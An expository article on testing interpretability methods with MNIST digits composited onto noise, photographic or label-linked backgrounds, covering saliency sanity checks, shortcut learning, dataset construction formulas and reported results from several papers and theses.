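# Digits on added backgrounds and grayscale controls in tests of interpretability methods

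## Why plain digits and photographs are both poor tests

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a few hundred kinds of animal. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the scores match the labels on many thousands of example images. No programmer writes the rule that separates a 3 from an 8, and a reader can learn very little from the finished weights. Interpretability methods are meant to show what a trained model has learned, or which parts of an input it uses.

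Researchers often test interpretability methods first on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 gray pixels with light strokes on black. The dataset is small and easy. In *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025), a network trained on only a tenth of the training images still classified 98.27% of the test digits correctly. New work continues to use MNIST. *FAME* (2026), for example, presents an explanation method and tests it mainly on MNIST and pictures of traffic signs. Collections of ordinary photographs, of which ImageNet is the best known, are at the other extreme, but neither they nor MNIST test an interpretability method well.

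### Three kinds of interpretability method

An attribution map is a heatmap that gives each pixel a score for its importance to one prediction. Many papers call it a saliency map. The simplest version uses the gradient. If S(x) is the model's score for a class on image x, the map is ∂S/∂x, which measures how much the score would move if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define several popular relatives:

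- Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, typically all black, to the real image, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two.
- Guided backpropagation throws away negative gradients on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a coarse grid of features, so its maps are blurrier.

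Other methods draw what the model has learned instead of analysing individual images. In a single-layer network, each digit class has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a 28 by 28 picture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, do something similar for a richer network, whose central layer multiplies two linear functions of its input. They break the weights for each class into a ranked set of patterns and display the top ones. On MNIST, these patterns look like a typical digit or one of its strokes. For deeper networks, researchers often use feature visualization, which searches for an image that strongly activates one unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, found that networks process these synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones, so the images may not show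 how a network ordinarily behaves.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity instead of on the image. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b) from a layer's activations h, and training sets W and b so that ŷ predicts a chosen property of the input, such as the digit's class or the thickness of its strokes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the idea, reported that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the layer but not that the model uses it, because a layer can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later step reads (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes on text models recovered a property at well above chance even when the experimenters had distributed that property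 through the data as random noise.

### Why a sensible-looking explanation is not enough

People judge the output of all these methods by looking at it, but an explanation can look sensible while misdescribing the model, and an accurate one can look wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that looks for tumours in X-rays. In its training data, every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom, and the model learns to look for the cross. An attribution map that marks the cross is therefore correct, but a user who expects to see a tumour will call it a bad map. The same user would be satisfied with a map that marked the tumour, even though it would misdescribe the model.

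The cross is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the network is meant to learn. Similarly, if most photographs of cows show pasture, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases and explains why ordinary testing misses them. In its toy dataset, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons always appear in the other two corners. The images can be sorted correctly in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules give the same answers on test images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other places, a simple network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed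 that it had learned position.

High accuracy therefore doesn't show which pixels a model uses, and neither does human approval of a heatmap. People tend to prefer clean maps to scattered ones, but *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) traces some of the scatter in gradient maps to the structure of the network, so a method that removes the scatter may also remove accurate information about the model.

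DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes fidelity from plausibility in its catalogue of evaluation methods. An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model does, and plausibility if it matches what people expect. To test fidelity, a researcher needs images for which the right answer is known in advance. For attribution maps, that answer is a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that the maker of a dataset knows to carry the label. DFKI acknowledges that using a mask assumes that a model that predicts accurately must be using the evidence the maker intended. This assumption is only safe if nothing else in the images predicts the label, a condition that some synthetic datasets do not meet.

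### What plain MNIST fails to catch

A mask for MNIST is easy to get, since the strokes are the pixels that are not black. But the rest of the image is empty, so a plain digit barely tests for one of the main errors an attribution method can make, which is marking irrelevant content.

An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that highlights sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for some ImageNet photographs with the heatmaps of common attribution methods and found the two strikingly similar. On an MNIST digit, the only sharp changes lie along the strokes, so an edge detector neatly outlines the digit. A viewer could easily mistake that outline for an explanation of why the network chose "0", although it would be the same for any network.

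Adebayo and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, one with the correct labels and one with randomly shuffled labels. The second network memorized its training images, to over 95% accuracy, but did no better than guessing on new digits. It had not learned to recognize the shape of a zero, so a good explanation of its output for a zero should differ from the first network's. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance across most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores changed, but the zero remained clearly visible, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, and those two methods passed the paper's checks.

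If black is coded as 0, gradient times input is exactly zero at every background pixel, whatever the gradient is there, so the map can highlight only the strokes. This holds whether the network is trained or has random weights. Integrated gradients with a black baseline behaves the same way, because it multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline. For gradient times input, the zeros depend on how the experimenter codes the pixels. Kayyam and colleagues, for instance, subtract 0.1307 from each MNIST pixel and divide by 0.3081, which turns black into about −0.42 and means that gradient times input can highlight the background too.

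Plain digits make an existing fault harder to see, but their empty background is only part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues found the effect particularly prominent on MNIST but saw something similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. In their ImageNet maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after they replaced the weights in several blocks of the network with random values.

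Pictures of weights can also mislead on plain digits. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025) compares two single-layer MNIST classifiers. The one trained with the standard objective, cross-entropy, reaches 92.50% accuracy on the test digits, and the one trained with harmonic loss reaches 92.49%. The harmonic-loss model's weight pictures look like digits, with values close to zero around the border. The standard model's pictures are hard to read and have no such clean border. But the margins of MNIST images are nearly always black, and a weight on a pixel that never changes can't help tell one digit from another. Two models can therefore behave much the same on this dataset even when their pictures might suggest that only one of them uses the margins.

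Pearce and colleagues saw a similar effect. In models trained without any safeguard against overfitting, the top patterns concentrated on certain outlying pixels. Adding random noise to the training images produced patterns that looked more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) likewise reports that training with noise removes large values at the edge of the image and improves accuracy on held-out digits. This is probably because noise makes previously constant pixels vary, so stray weights on them start to increase the model's error. An added background should have the same effect, and it can be far more varied than noise.

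MNIST still has uses. Pearce and colleagues call it a "semi-controlled environment", and they used it for one test with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The challenge network outputs "true" if an image closely resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. Their method recovered the target image from the weights alone, as a single dominant pattern. However, the known answer came from an invented labelling rule, not from the ordinary task of reading digits.

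### What photographs leave unknown

Photographs have plenty of irrelevant content, but they have no known correct explanation against which to check a heatmap, because object, background, texture and colour vary together. Domeniconi and colleagues mention bird species that appear in ImageNet only against particular surroundings, such as trees. If a heatmap for such a bird marks the leaves, either the method has failed or the model uses the leaves, and the photograph gives no way to tell which. An outline of the bird cannot serve as a ground-truth mask, since the correct explanation may include pixels outside it. Domeniconi and colleagues call ground truth for real-world images "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason. The correct explanation depends on which features the model uses, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

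There is good evidence that classifiers use cues of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues describe a green, hilly landscape with no animals that a network captioned as a herd of grazing sheep, and a cat with the skin texture of an elephant that standard networks classify as an elephant. Another network appeared to detect pneumonia from X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Noise or Signal* (2020) adds that models can overuse texture and colour, which people also use, but less. *Feature Engineering is Not Dead* (2025) similarly claims that accuracies above 95% on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, often owe more to colour and texture than to structure.

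Researchers have tried to test interpretability methods without a known correct answer. Some ask people to mark the relevant region, but this measures plausibility, for the reasons already given. Others alter parts of the image and check whether the prediction changes. This requires no mask, but the resulting scores have other faults. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that a map highlighting every pixel equally gets the best value on one widely used score.

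Requirements for memory, fast graphics processors, training time and annotation are also among the obstacles that keep students and researchers from running evaluations on large images, according to Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis in *SVEA*. These requirements matter more in tests of interpretability methods than in most applications, because checks such as the shuffled-label test require a new network for every condition.

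### What a dataset in between should offer

The most important requirement is knowing which pixels are relevant. The usual way to meet it is to build the image from parts, by drawing a shape or pasting a digit onto a separate background. The maker then knows where the object is and gets the mask without extra work.

The rest of the image should then contain something that could mislead a method, such as edges, textures and bright patches unrelated to the label. Domeniconi and colleagues built such a dataset by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape was either filled or empty, giving six classes, and its colour, rotation, size and position were random. All classes shared the same set of backgrounds, and the test images used different backgrounds from the training images. Their models reached about 99% test accuracy. Since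 the scenes could not predict the class, the researchers treat any attribution to the background as an error. This working rule is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption about accurate models described above.

A test's difficulty should be adjustable so that an experimenter can find where a method begins to fail. The *mnist+context dataset*, posted on the data-sharing site figshare, puts MNIST digits on random noise or CIFAR-10 photographs and has a setting for the digit's transparency. As transparency rises, the background interferes more with the digit's strokes.

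Legibility, meaning how reliably a person can still read the digit, also matters in this setting. At high transparency the digit becomes ambiguous, and a mask meant to mark the evidence for a "4" is of little use if no one can see a 4. Making the task harder tends to make the digit less legible, but it seems possible to make the task difficult while keeping the digit readable. Pearce and colleagues added noise with a norm of 1, about three times that of an average digit (about 0.3), and describe the result as heavily distorted but still discernible.

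Training should also require little computation. MNIST-1D, which Sattarzadeh and colleagues adopted for their benchmark, is the extreme case. Each sample is a row of only 40 numbers. To make one, a program takes a 12-point pattern that stands for a digit, pads it with extra points, shifts and distorts it, adds noise and shrinks the result. At least 70% of the points in a sample do not belong to the pattern. The benchmark's network has 13,960 adjustable parameters, reaches 87.7% accuracy and does not need a graphics processor. A user can repeat the experiments within a few minutes.

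These datasets can be roughly ordered from plain digits to photographs. MNIST-1D has distracting content and a known pattern, but its samples are signals, not recognizable pictures. Fashion-MNIST keeps the size and gray values of MNIST and makes the classes harder to tell apart, but the area around each garment stays empty. Digits on added backgrounds come next. The standard versions date from 2007, and *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) still uses two of them, one with patches of natural images and one with random noise. Rendered shapes on crowded scenes add colour and larger images and keep the mask. CIFAR-10 consists of very small real photographs and has no mask.

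Kayyam and colleagues recently tested a method on such a progression from digits to photographs, but without the steps that add backgrounds. Their method explains a prediction by pointing to training images that resemble the input. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). In one version of their network, classification accuracy fell from 99.41% on MNIST to 92.65% on Fashion-MNIST, 75.73% on CIFAR-10 and 38.20% on CIFAR-100, then rose to 65.54% on Stanford Dogs. The researchers did not tune the networks heavily, so the exact values matter less than the overall fall.

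When an interpretability method works on one dataset and fails on the next, the cause is hard to identify because several things change at once. Between Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the images gain colour, backgrounds, and variation in lighting and pose. Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the number of classes grows tenfold and the number of training images per class drops from 5,000 to 500. With a digit on an added background, an experimenter can hold the digit, its label and its mask fixed and change only the background.

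## How a background is added and why it makes the task harder

To change only the background, an experimenter needs a rule for combining a digit with another picture. The usual rule is compositing, which a program applies to each pixel separately:

image = mask × digit + (1 − mask) × background

The mask is 1 where the digit covers the background, 0 where the background shows, and between 0 and 1 along the edges of the strokes. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a white stroke pixel with a mask value of 0.4 over a gray background of 0.5 has a final brightness of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

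MNIST has no separate masks, but its strokes fade to black at the edges, so each pixel's gray value can serve as its mask value, with the digit painted pure white. Another option is to set the mask to 1 at every pixel that isn't black and keep the original gray values. The results look alike on a dark background, but on a bright one the second method leaves a dark rim around each stroke, which gives a network an extra cue. Either method also requires a cut-off for the gray edge pixels if the scoring method treats every pixel as inside or outside the ground-truth mask.

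### Kinds of background

The simplest background is independent noise, with a random gray value for each pixel. The main alternative is patches cut from photographs. Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues made the standard versions of both in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures* (2007). These are random backgrounds, because they were selected without regard to the digit's label. *Wildlife MNIST* (2023) also has a version with label-linked backgrounds, where all digits of a class share one texture.

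Voina, Shea-Brown and Mihalas (2023), in *A biologically inspired architecture with switching units*, describe the experiments behind the *mnist+context dataset* and call its transparency setting T. If T runs from 0 to 1, the mask is in effect multiplied by 1 − T, so the strokes are solid at T = 0 and only the background remains at T = 1. *The n-MNIST handwritten digit dataset* makes digits harder to read without compositing them onto a background. One of its versions reduces the contrast of the whole image and adds Gaussian noise both on the strokes and around them.

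MNIST-M uses a different formula. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), which introduced this set, takes random patches from colour photographs and computes

image = |background − digit|

for each pixel and each colour channel. *Learning to adapt class-specific features across domains for semantic segmentation* (2020) specifies that both pictures have values from 0 to 1. Where the digit is 0, the background stays as it was. Where the digit is 1, the result is 1 minus the background, so the stroke looks like a photographic negative of whatever lies behind it. A bright patch gets a dark stroke and a dark patch gets a bright one.

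White strokes disappear on a white background. Inverting the background under each stroke avoids this, but the interior of a stroke then disappears on mid-gray, because a stroke pixel differs from the background value b it replaced by |1 − 2b|, which is zero at b = 0.5. A thin dark outline remains, because a half-covered edge pixel on mid-gray comes out at |0.5 − 0.5| = 0, which is black. In MNIST-M, no single brightness or colour marks a stroke, so a network has to detect where the background is inverted.

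*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) introduced Cluttered MNIST, which places a digit at a random position on a larger blank image and then adds 8 by 8 pixel fragments of other MNIST digits. A 60 by 60 image gets four fragments and a 100 by 100 image gets eight. The task is to name the one complete digit. Because the fragments are real pen strokes, a network can't distinguish them from the digit by brightness or texture and has to identify which strokes form a whole digit. A fragment may also overlap the digit, in which case some pixels belong to both and the mask becomes ambiguous.

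On 60 by 60 images, clutter raised the error of a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, from 2.31% to 7.83%. It raised the error of a network without such filters from 3.7% to 13.2%, and that of the paper's own model, which looks at six small regions of each image in turn, from 1.86% to 5.88%. On the larger images with eight fragments, a similar convolutional network had an error of 16.51%. *Enriched Deep Recurrent Visual Attention Model for Multiple Object Recognition* (2017) later reported less than half the error of earlier models on that version, so much of the difficulty was due to the models of the time. *Recurrent Attention Models with Object-centric Capsule Representation for Multi-object Recognition* (2021) made the task harder by putting two digits and six fragments in each image, and reports an error of 7.12% for its better model.

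Even clutter chosen without regard to the label can leave an unintended cue. A region with a whole digit usually contains more lit pixels than one with a fragment, so a model could find the digit by brightness alone. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* (2016) changed how the clutter is made and varied its amount to prevent this.

### The 2007 digit sets

Larochelle and colleagues wanted to find out whether deep networks, whose training had only recently become practical, would keep their advantage on harder problems. Earlier comparisons had relied on MNIST, where many methods do well. A much harder set, NORB, contains stereo photographs of toys with varying lighting, viewing angle and clutter, and general-purpose methods did poorly on it. The researchers set out to cover some of the territory between the two by adding known sources of variation to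 MNIST. They made four sets of digits:

- In mnist-rot, each digit has a random rotation.
- In mnist-back-rand, the background is independent noise, with every gray value from 0 to 255 equally likely.
- In mnist-back-image, the background is a random patch from one of 20 black-and-white pictures that the researchers downloaded from the internet.
- In mnist-rot-back-image, the digits have both a random rotation and a picture background.

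The researchers rejected patches whose pixel values varied little. Otherwise, some digits would have had a nearly uniform background, such as clear sky, and been almost as easy as plain ones. The researchers mention no separate pictures for the test images. Because the tens of thousands of patches came from only 20 pictures, much of the test scenery probably also appeared in the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how a network would perform on entirely new backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues avoided this problem in their crowded scenes by using different backgrounds for training and testing.

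Each set has 10,000 images for training, 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing. For comparison, the researchers split plain MNIST the same way and called the result mnist-basic. All these sets have far fewer training images than standard MNIST, which makes even plain digits harder to classify.

The simplest neural network in the comparison had one hidden layer, a layer of units between the pixels and the class scores. DBN-3, a deep belief network with three hidden layers, did best of the neural networks on noise backgrounds. In a deep belief network, each layer first learns to model patterns in its input without labels, and training with labels then adjusts the whole network.

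Those results are now dated. *Evolving Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2017) used an evolutionary search to design convolutional networks and tested them on the same sets. The table gives test errors from both papers. The 2017 figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Network | mnist-basic | mnist-back-rand | mnist-back-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (Larochelle and colleagues) | 4.69% | 20.04% | 27.41% |
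| DBN-3 (Larochelle and colleagues) | 3.11% | 6.73% | 16.31% |
| Convolutional (*Evolving Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*) | 1.28% | 3.59% | 4.62% |

The best single runs of the convolutional networks reached 2.80% error on noise and 4.53% on picture patches. These results are nearly a decade old, and a current network might well do better. The fair comparison is with mnist-basic, and picture patches multiply the convolutional networks' error there by about 3.6. *An Approach for Efficient Neural Architecture Search Space Definition* (2023) lists the lowest published errors on standard MNIST as 0.16% and 0.17%, which are much lower, but standard MNIST has several times as many training images, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of the backgrounds.

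All three kinds of network made more errors on noise than on a plain background, and more still on picture patches. The deep belief network (DBN-3) made about a third as many errors as the simplest network on noise, and about 60% as many on picture patches. A deep belief network with a single, larger hidden layer had an error of 9.80% on noise, about half that of the simplest network, and 16.15% on picture patches, no worse than DBN-3. Much of the gain over the simplest network therefore seems to have come from the training without labels or from the extra units, rather than from depth.

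The reported errors for the rotated sets are less certain. On mnist-rot-back-image, the 2007 paper gives an error of 42.17% for the simplest network, while the 2017 paper attributes 62.16% to the same source. The two papers agree on the sets with backgrounds but no rotation, so the discrepancy does not affect the comparison above.

An added background can also make the task harder because the network was not trained on such backgrounds, which accounts for most of the difficulty of MNIST-M. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, a network trained on plain MNIST classified 57.49% of MNIST-M digits correctly, and one trained on MNIST-M classified 98.91% correctly. The later *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) reports 52.25% and 95.96% for the same comparison, a similar gap.

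Voina and colleagues similarly found that a network trained on digits over noise did worse on digits over CIFAR-10 photographs than a network trained on those photographs. Further training nearly closed the gap. But a network trained on one kind of background and then on the other lost much of its accuracy on the first. This happened with both a small network and a much deeper one. An experimenter who adds backgrounds only at test time is therefore measuring something different from one who also trains on them. If an interpretability method gives strange results in the first case, the cause may be that the network can no longer do the task.

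### Why similar neighbouring pixels make it harder

Nearby pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, while pixels in independent noise are unrelated. Larochelle and colleagues suspected that this correlation was the main reason picture patches caused more errors than noise. But photographs also contain edges and lines that can resemble strokes, and their gray values, unlike those in the noise, are not equally common. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they changed the correlation and kept each pixel's distribution the same.

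They began by drawing a random number s for every pixel from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which specifies how the numbers vary together. Its covariance matrix was a mixture:

Σ = (1 − w) × I + w × K

Here I is the identity matrix, which makes all pixels independent, and K is a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 6 pixels, which makes nearby pixels similar. In its usual form, such a kernel gives a correlation of 0.99 between adjacent pixels, 0.61 at a distance of 6 pixels and 0.14 at 12. The six datasets used weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Each pixel's variance is 1 in both I and K, so it stays at 1 whatever the weight.

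The next step converts each s into a gray value between 0 and 255, with all values equally likely. The printed formula is p = erf(s/√2), multiplied by 255, where erf is the error function. This can't be right, because erf runs from −1 to 1 and half of the resulting pixels would be negative. The correct version follows from the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, written Φ(s), which is the probability that a draw falls at or below s:

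Φ(s) = (1 + erf(s/√2)) / 2

If s is drawn from that distribution, Φ(s) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For instance, Φ(s) is at most 0.3 exactly when s is among the lowest 30% of draws, which happens 30% of the time. Multiplying Φ(s) by 255 gives the range and even spread that the paper describes. The printed expression equals 2Φ(s) − 1, which is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The researchers probably used the correct formula and misprinted it. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset from the printed version and sets negative values to zero will turn half the background black.

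The conversion barely changes the correlations. A correlation of 0.5 between two values of s becomes about 0.48 between the gray values.

Larochelle and colleagues tested two deep networks, DBN-3 and one other, and a support vector machine, which classifies an image by comparing it with selected training examples. The error of all three rose as the correlation increased, and the deep networks' advantage shrank. Correlation can therefore make the task harder by itself, but it may not explain the whole difference between noise and photographs. The researchers kept the layer sizes of the deep networks fixed across the six datasets and acknowledged that larger networks might have performed better on the more complex backgrounds.

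The effect makes sense if a network detects a stroke by adding up the brightness of many pixels. Consider the average of n background pixels, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For independent pixels, ρ = 0 and the variance is σ²/n, so the noise shrinks as the network averages over more pixels. With positive correlation, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many pixels the network uses. For example, if a whole area is brighter than usual, averaging over more of its pixels doesn't remove the extra brightness.

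Gray values spread evenly from 0 to 255 have a standard deviation of 255/√12, or about 73.6. The average of 100 pixels has a standard deviation of about 7.4 if ρ = 0 and about 52 if ρ = 0.5. A solid white stroke has a brightness of 255, which is 127.5 above the average background, or about 17 standard deviations with independent noise but only 2.4 with correlated noise. On a correlated background, a network that only adds up brightness can therefore mistake a bright patch for a stroke.

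Correlation doesn't have to be a disadvantage, though, because a network can cancel the brightness that neighbouring areas share. It can do this by subtracting the average of n = 100 nearby background pixels from the average of 100 candidate stroke pixels. If all pairs of pixels have the same correlation ρ, the variance of this difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0.5, its standard deviation is again about 7.4. In real backgrounds the correlation falls with distance, so the cancellation is less complete and works best between close neighbours.

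This calculation suggests that the 2007 models failed to use information in the images. Convolutional filters can easily learn to compare neighbouring pixels, which may be one reason convolutional networks did so much better on picture patches. An accurate explanation may therefore have to mark some background pixels, since a network that subtracts the surroundings is using them.

### How far the digit stays readable

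Legibility depends partly on stroke contrast, the difference in brightness between a stroke and its surroundings. For a solid white stroke on a background of brightness b, the contrast is 1 − b. A transparency of T reduces this to (1 − T)(1 − b). On a background with an average brightness of 0.5, a digit with T = 0.8 is only 0.1 brighter than its surroundings, or about 25 gray levels out of 255.

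Whether 25 levels are enough depends on the background. For 100 pixels of independent noise, 25 levels is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the average, so the stroke should still stand out as a slightly brighter area. If the pixels have a correlation of 0.5, 25 levels is only half a standard deviation, and the reader has to rely on the edges of the stroke. Legibility at the same transparency setting can therefore differ considerably between noise and photographs, and also differ between smooth and busy photographs.

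Low resolution also makes the task harder because an MNIST stroke is only a few pixels wide. Pixel-sized noise can break a stroke into pieces, and a thin branch or crack in a photograph can look like part of one. *Emergence of foveal image sampling from learning to attend in visual scenes* includes a set in which the digits range from a third to three times their normal size. The smallest are about 9 pixels across, which leaves little room for the gap that separates a 3 from an 8.

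An experimenter could set the limit on difficulty by measuring how well people read the digits. Readers would name digits shown at several levels of transparency, mixed with plain digits. The limit would be the highest transparency at which their accuracy stays close to their accuracy on plain digits. Plain digits are the right standard because some MNIST digits are ambiguous even without a background. Display size and viewing time need to stay the same, since a noisy digit can be easier to read when it is small enough for the eye to blur neighbouring pixels. A few hundred images per level would be enough for a rough limit, since the standard error is about one percentage point with 400 images and 95% accuracy.

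None of these datasets appears to come with a measurement of how well people can read its digits. Larochelle and colleagues report no human reading test. Both MNIST-M papers claim that the task becomes "only slightly harder" for a person, but they give no figures. This is plausible for most images, though the mid-gray problem suggests that some are much harder to read than others. The description of the *mnist+context dataset* gives no figure for how much transparency a reader can tolerate.

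Convolutional networks classify about 95% of the mnist-back-image digits correctly, so most of the images must contain enough information to identify the digit. Images that lacked this information therefore can't have caused most of the simplest network's 27.41% error in 2007. But high network accuracy doesn't guarantee that people can read the images, because a network can learn the statistics of a background from thousands of examples and detect differences too faint for a person to notice.

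Discarding every image that readers get wrong would make the remaining images easier to interpret, but it could also undo the random choice of backgrounds. If a 1 is harder to see on a busy photograph than an 8, for example, removing the unreadable images would leave the 1s with smoother backgrounds on average, and the background would begin to predict the label. Setting one transparency limit for all classes before anyone looks at the individual images avoids this problem.

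## When the background predicts the label

A randomly chosen background makes a digit harder to find and can't help a network identify it. If the background is instead linked to the label, a network can learn that link and may hardly need the digit. The two kinds of dataset can contain the same digits and background pictures, and differ only in how these are paired.

Suppose an experimenter sorts a collection of pictures into ten pools, one for each digit class. For every digit, a program takes a background from the class's own pool with probability q, and otherwise from a pool chosen at random from all ten. Someone who saw only the background and named the class that owns its pool would be right with probability

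q + (1 − q)/10

At q = 0 the backgrounds are random, so predicting the label from the background alone is 10% accurate, no better than guessing. Accuracy rises to 55% at q = 0.5 and 100% at q = 1. Changing q does not change the background pictures, so pixel correlation and typical legibility stay about the same. If networks trained at q = 0 and q = 1 consistently produce different heatmaps, the link between background and label is the likely reason.

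### Giving each digit its own backgrounds

Hidayat (2026), in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, built training sets in which the background always identifies the label. Each digit class has its own N pictures from CIFAR-10, shared with no other class, and the digit appears as a black shape on top of one of them. N ranges from 1 to 64 in the experiments. A larger N makes the shortcut harder to learn because the network has to memorize more pictures. MNIST has about 6,000 training digits per class, so each picture appears behind thousands of digits at N = 1 and behind fewer than a hundred at N = 64.

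The thesis tests the trained networks on new digits with three kinds of background:

- Matching backgrounds keep the training pairs. A network can do well here either by reading the digit or by recognizing the picture.
- Reassigned backgrounds are the same pictures, now paired with other classes. The network has met all of them in training, so a fall in accuracy must come from the changed pairing.
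- Unseen backgrounds are CIFAR-10 pictures that the experimenter kept out of training. They remove the learned link but also introduce new scenery, which can lower accuracy by itself, as Voina and colleagues found with their noise and photograph backgrounds. A fall here has two possible causes.

As a control, Hidayat trained another network on digits without any background. It classified about 94% of new digits correctly, so the black shapes contain enough information for the task.

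Most of the results are for LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters. Its accuracy on matching backgrounds was high at every N. The table gives accuracy on the other two tests for a single LeNet and for eight LeNets whose predicted probabilities Hidayat averaged. The main question of the thesis was whether such averaging reduces reliance on shortcuts.

| Predictor | N = 4, reassigned | N = 4, unseen | N = 8, reassigned |
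|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 37.5% | 45.7% | 71.3% |
| Average of eight | 42.1% | 67.6% | 88.4% |

At N = 32 and above, a single network correctly classified more than 91% of the digits on reassigned backgrounds. The background still predicted the label perfectly in the network's training data, but the network mostly used the digit. Anyone who builds a label-linked dataset to test heatmaps therefore has to check that the network learned the link. Otherwise, a heatmap that correctly ignores the background will count as a failure.

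At N = 4, both predictors did worse on reassigned backgrounds than on unseen ones, apparently because the predictors had learned to associate the reassigned backgrounds with other labels. Hidayat is cautious about the comparison because the two tests differ in more than how backgrounds are paired with labels.

Accuracy doesn't show what kind of mistake a network makes, so the thesis also reports a background-follow rate. This is how often the network, given a reassigned background, predicts the class that had that background in training. The rate was near 100% at the smallest values of N. At N = 8 it was 26.9% for one network and 16.3% for the average of eight.

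A network that ignored backgrounds would probably still have a follow rate above zero. For the average of eight, accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, which is possible only if some digits kept a background from their own class and so counted towards both. A random reshuffling of ten classes leaves one class in place on average, so a network that used only the digit would have a follow rate of about 10%. If Hidayat reshuffled in this way, the follow rate for the average of eight was within about six points of that level. The rate also measures only the combined answer, and as Hidayat points out, the individual networks may still depend on the background and cancel one another's errors.

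The value of N at which a network starts using the digit depends on its training. The networks above minimized squared error. With cross-entropy, the more usual objective for classifiers, a single LeNet scored about 38% on reassigned backgrounds at N = 8, which is 33.1 points lower than with squared error. Two larger networks, with about 175,000 and 369,000 parameters, scored 13.0% and 26.6%. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorize more backgrounds and so keep using the shortcut at higher values of N. But the larger of these two scored higher, and all the networks had the same training settings, which may have suited LeNet best. The thesis treats the comparison as evidence about this benchmark only.

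The colour of the digit, which an experimenter may choose for legibility, can also change how far a network relies on the background. In *Masking your problems away*, a thesis from the same TU Delft project, Nouwens (2026) trained LeNet with cross-entropy on similar images and tested it on unseen backgrounds. With one background per class, accuracy was 15%, barely above guessing, and with 64 it almost matched the accuracy on familiar backgrounds. With 32, the network reached only about 80% on black or white digits, but on magenta digits it did nearly as well as on familiar backgrounds. Magenta is rarer in CIFAR-10 photographs, which probably makes the digit easier to pick out.

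Nouwens mainly tested a masking layer, a few extra convolutions in front of the classifier that scale each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. The layer learns together with the classifier, and its output resembles a built-in attribution map. With up to four backgrounds per class, the masks highlighted random details. With eight or more, some versions of the layer produced masks that clearly showed the digit.

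The simplest version, which multiplies the image by the mask, produced a nearly uniform mask for black digits. Multiplying can only darken pixels, and a darker background makes a black digit harder to see. The classifier that received the masked image did as well on unseen backgrounds as one without a masking layer, so it must have been using the digit whenever its accuracy was high. The nearly uniform mask showed only that rescaling the pixels did not help.

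### Shortcuts confined to a small patch

A shortcut doesn't have to fill the whole background. Decoy MNIST, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), adds a 4 by 4 gray square in a randomly chosen corner of each digit image. In the training set, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y for a digit y, so a 0 gets a white square and a 9 gets a dark one with brightness 30. In the test set the brightness is random. (Colored MNIST puts a similar link into the colour of the digit.)

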